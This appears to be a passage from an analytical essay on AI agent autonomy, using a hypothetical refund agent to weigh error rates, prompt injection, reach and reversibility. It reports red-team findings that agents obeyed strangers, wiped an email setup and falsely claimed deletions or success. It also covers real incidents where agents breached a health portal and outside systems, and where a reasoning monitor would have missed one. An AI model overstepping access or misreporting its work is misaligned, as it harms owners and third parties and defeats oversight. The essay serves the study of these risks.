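Repairing half the errors raises the 67% to about 82%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 96%. But an agent can only repair errors that it notices and can still undo. The kettle agent can redo a wrong lookup, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

Agents can also build on their errors. The formula doesn't show this because it gives only the share of runs with no errors. Suppose every step after the first mistake is also wrong because the agent is working on the wrong order. The share of clean runs is still 67%, but the average number of wrong steps in a 20-step run rises from 0.4 to about 3.7, and a failed run contains about 11 wrong steps instead of one or two.

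Errors may also cluster in hard cases. If the agent makes no errors on nine complaints in ten and gets 20% of the steps wrong on the tenth, its average error rate is still 2% per step, but 90% of its runs are clean. Feng and colleagues reasonably warn that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes, but a per-step error rate is a poor predictor of how often this will happen. The shop would learn more by counting how many complaints end correctly and examining how bad the other outcomes are.

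### Instructions in fetched text

An agent can also go wrong by following instructions in a web page, document or email as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. It is possible because the model receives everything as text in one context, including the shop's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email. Shapira and colleagues argue that this makes instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable" to the model, and that prompt injection is therefore a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

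Before OpenAI released plugins in March 2023, its testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company used these findings to design its restrictions and cited the findings as one reason for releasing plugins gradually.

Live data and write actions are much riskier together than either is alone. A model that can pay refunds but reads only what the shop's staff have written may still make mistakes, but a stranger can't easily cause them. If a model reads strangers' emails but can only draft replies, an employee has a chance to catch a misleading draft. If the model has both abilities, a stranger's words can lead to a payment from the shop's account. A refund agent needs both to do its job, so the shop can't solve the problem by removing one.

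Ordinary code can limit what an injected instruction achieves. If the refund tool's code rejects any amount above what the customer paid and returns money only to the original card, those limits hold whatever the model has read. An instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in emails is weaker protection, because the model might not follow it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* looks more closely at what agents with email and file access can do to their owners. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging services, memory and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each used email and the chat service Discord, and had its own isolated virtual machine that ran day and night. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.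 For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

The study describes eleven cases in detail, along with some attempts that didn't work, but gives no failure rates. It aimed to prove that weaknesses exist, and one clear example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The examples don't show how often an ordinary owner would run into one.

In the first case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, and then did so. The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the email software by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but the owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Ash had asked for approval before the reset, its most drastic action,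 but it asked the researcher when it should have asked its owner.

Agents obeyed most requests from strangers that did not look obviously harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that were unrelated to that researcher. Another refused a request for just a Social Security number but later sent the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. After a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, they did so for at least nine days. In some cases, an agent responded to a small request by starting a background program with no instruction to stop, and reported success.

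These reports cause harm of their own. A chatbot's wrong answer misinforms one reader, but when an agent wrongly records that it has deleted a file, the owner and other programs may later act on that record. If the kettle shop's agent noted "refund paid" after a failed payment, the next employee to open the order would tell the customer to wait for the money.

The agents did refuse some requests, including one to help fake the sender of an email. One agent persuaded another that it had become too willing to do what a researcher asked, and the second agreed to stop. Two agents also correctly identified an attempt to manipulate them, though Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents had checked the story with the account that might have been compromised.

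Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, rate the agents' autonomy at level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5. An agent at level 3 must recognise when a task is beyond its competence and hand control to a person, and these agents didn't do that reliably. Yet they could install software, run any command and change their own configuration, powers that Shapira and colleagues consider appropriate to level 4.

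The low rating therefore reflects how well the agents knew their limits and is a poor guide to how much they could do. They would also rate fairly low on a scale based on user involvement, because people started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. The same agents reach the top of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, which depends on whether the model can write and run new code. A buyer who saw only "level 2", where Mirsky puts a robot vacuum cleaner, would not expect a system that can disable its own email.

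### Two incidents in 2026

Shapira and colleagues set out to break their agents, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal without OpenAI intending it. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

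OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, and the agency noticed the email a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports his complaint that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

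The other incident is a group of four. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and went on to break into outside systems.

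Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed the prompts. After a longer investigation, it concluded that they had shown "biased reasoning" by discounting evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness" by taking harmful actions to finish a task. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that episode. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide its actions.

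The models in both incidents lacked safeguards that the companies' products normally have, and Anthropic's had been told to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about what the kettle shop's agent would do. But they do show that an agent can reach systems nobody meant to give it access to, in OpenAI's case during a task that required only reading.

### The argument against full autonomy

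Mitchell and colleagues had argued against building fully autonomous agents the year before. Their case comes down to this:

1. The more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent is one to which people have ceded all control.
3. Partly autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
4. Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

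To support the first premise, they reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents may serve or damage. They then judged how each value is affected as a system becomes more autonomous. For five of them, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user, both benefits and risks can grow. For most of the rest, including privacy, safety and security, they found that risk increases. They reached these judgements by reasoning, and did not count incidents at each level or give a method for weighing the values against each other.

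They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a nuclear war, but the shop could survive a few wrong refunds.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) criticises an "autonomy-first" mindset, the assumption that less human involvement is always better, and argues for systems in which people and agents work together. It objects to deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development", which leaves open the possibility of accepting them later, while Mitchell and colleagues set no time limit on their objection.

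### Control, reach and reversibility

One reply to the first premise is that an agent's level of autonomy matters less than what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. The calculator agent is harmless even though it never consults anyone, but an agent that asks before every payment may still cause harm if its user always says yes.

A rough formula helps to compare these effects. Suppose an agent left alone would take *w* wrong actions in a month, a reviewer stops a share *q* of them, and each one that gets through costs *c* after whatever repair is possible. The expected loss is then

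*w*(1 − *q*)*c*.

Removing the reviewer sets *q*, the share of wrong actions caught, to zero. The loss rises by only about 16% if the reviewer was as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, but tenfold if the reviewer was catching 90% of wrong actions. Reach and reversibility affect *c*, the loss from each wrong action. If every wrong refund would have been for £400, a £40 limit in the payment tool cuts the loss by nine-tenths, no matter who is reviewing.

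So the first premise holds if everything else stays the same and the person giving up control was using it well, but it can fail when something else changes too. Replacing a tired reviewer with a good automated check gives the user less control, yet in Anthropic's experiment the check stopped far more of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly answer that people still control such a system through the check they built, but then "control" no longer refers only to what the user does.

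They have a stronger answer in their discussion of security. At their first four levels, developers control what code an agent can run, so they can block some kinds of damage in advance. At the top level, the model can write new code and may create breaches that the developers did not foresee. The formula works only if the shop can fix *c* beforehand. The shop can do that when the agent's only way to spend money is `pay_refund`, but not when the agent can write code that bypasses the tool. The Medicare agent obtained some non-public data even though it had no permission to read it.

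This is the best argument for treating the top level as different in kind from the others. It also means that reach and autonomy are partly linked at that level, so saying that reach matters more is not enough. ASD addresses both by advising people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve what they do.

The first premise doesn't allow for the possibility that better models may reduce *w*. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. That is still a lot, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Greater capability can also raise *c*, because a model that is better at getting into other systems can do more harm when it goes wrong.

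### Whether full autonomy gives up all control

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it means only that a system can write and run new code, the premise is false for the sandboxed interpreter, whose user has given up very little control. If it means that nobody has any control left, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion then applies to hardly any product on sale. Even Feng and colleagues' highest level leaves the user an emergency off switch.

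The premise is more useful if it considers what control people can exercise in time, since the ability to stop an agent is little help to people who don't know they need to. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher spent over an hour making Ash give up one thing after another to atone for a privacy violation, until it agreed to leave the chat server. The owner then told it that it could stay, and it did. The owner could have ended the episode at any time during that hour but hadn't. OpenAI presumably could have stopped the Medicare agent at any moment, but its security staff didn't record the breach until almost two months later.

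On this reading, an agent running overnight with nobody watching may be close to fully autonomous while its owner sleeps, even if the owner has every right to stop it. The objection then applies to more than a few research systems, and to how people run agents as well as what developers build. The kettle shop could address part of the objection by letting its agent draft refunds at night and pay them in the morning.

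### Cases where leaving the user out might help

The third premise is that people do better by keeping some control. Mitchell and colleagues report finding "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". They acknowledge that some people want such agents in order to study human intelligence or offset human error, and that others expect artificial general intelligence to bring economic gains and help with problems like hunger. They answer that developers who build such a system should still leave people some control, but they don't estimate how much of the benefit would be lost as a result. Shapira and colleagues, who also favour limits, concede that restricting autonomy reduces these agents' value.

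Feng and colleagues think that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. The first is a closed environment, such as a simulation. The Claude incidents complicate this exception because everyone involved wrongly thought the environment was closed. They don't refute it, since it requires an environment that really is closed, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But a developer who relies on this exception has to check that the environment is isolated, because saying so in the prompt doesn't make it true.

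Checking afterwards is also hard. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident only after discovering that set, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Other monitors, including ones that block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

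The second exception is a task on which users make the results worse, for example because the information is too complex for them to follow. Feng and colleagues say it may be possible to demonstrate this, but they give no example of anyone doing so. The approval experiment found that people miss dangerous commands, but it didn't find that they make good ones worse.

Suppose the kettle agent would settle 97 of 100 complaints correctly, but the owner distrusts it and reverses ten of its decisions. If eight of those decisions were right and two were wrong, the shop ends up with 91 correct outcomes instead of the 97 it would have had if the owner had left the agent alone.

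That is a good reason for the owner to stop second-guessing ordinary refunds, but it doesn't justify giving up the ability to stop the agent if it starts refunding every order in the database. The owner could stop it without reviewing any complaints. A shop that fully accepted Feng and colleagues' second exception could still cap refunds at £200 a day and keep the password to the payment account.
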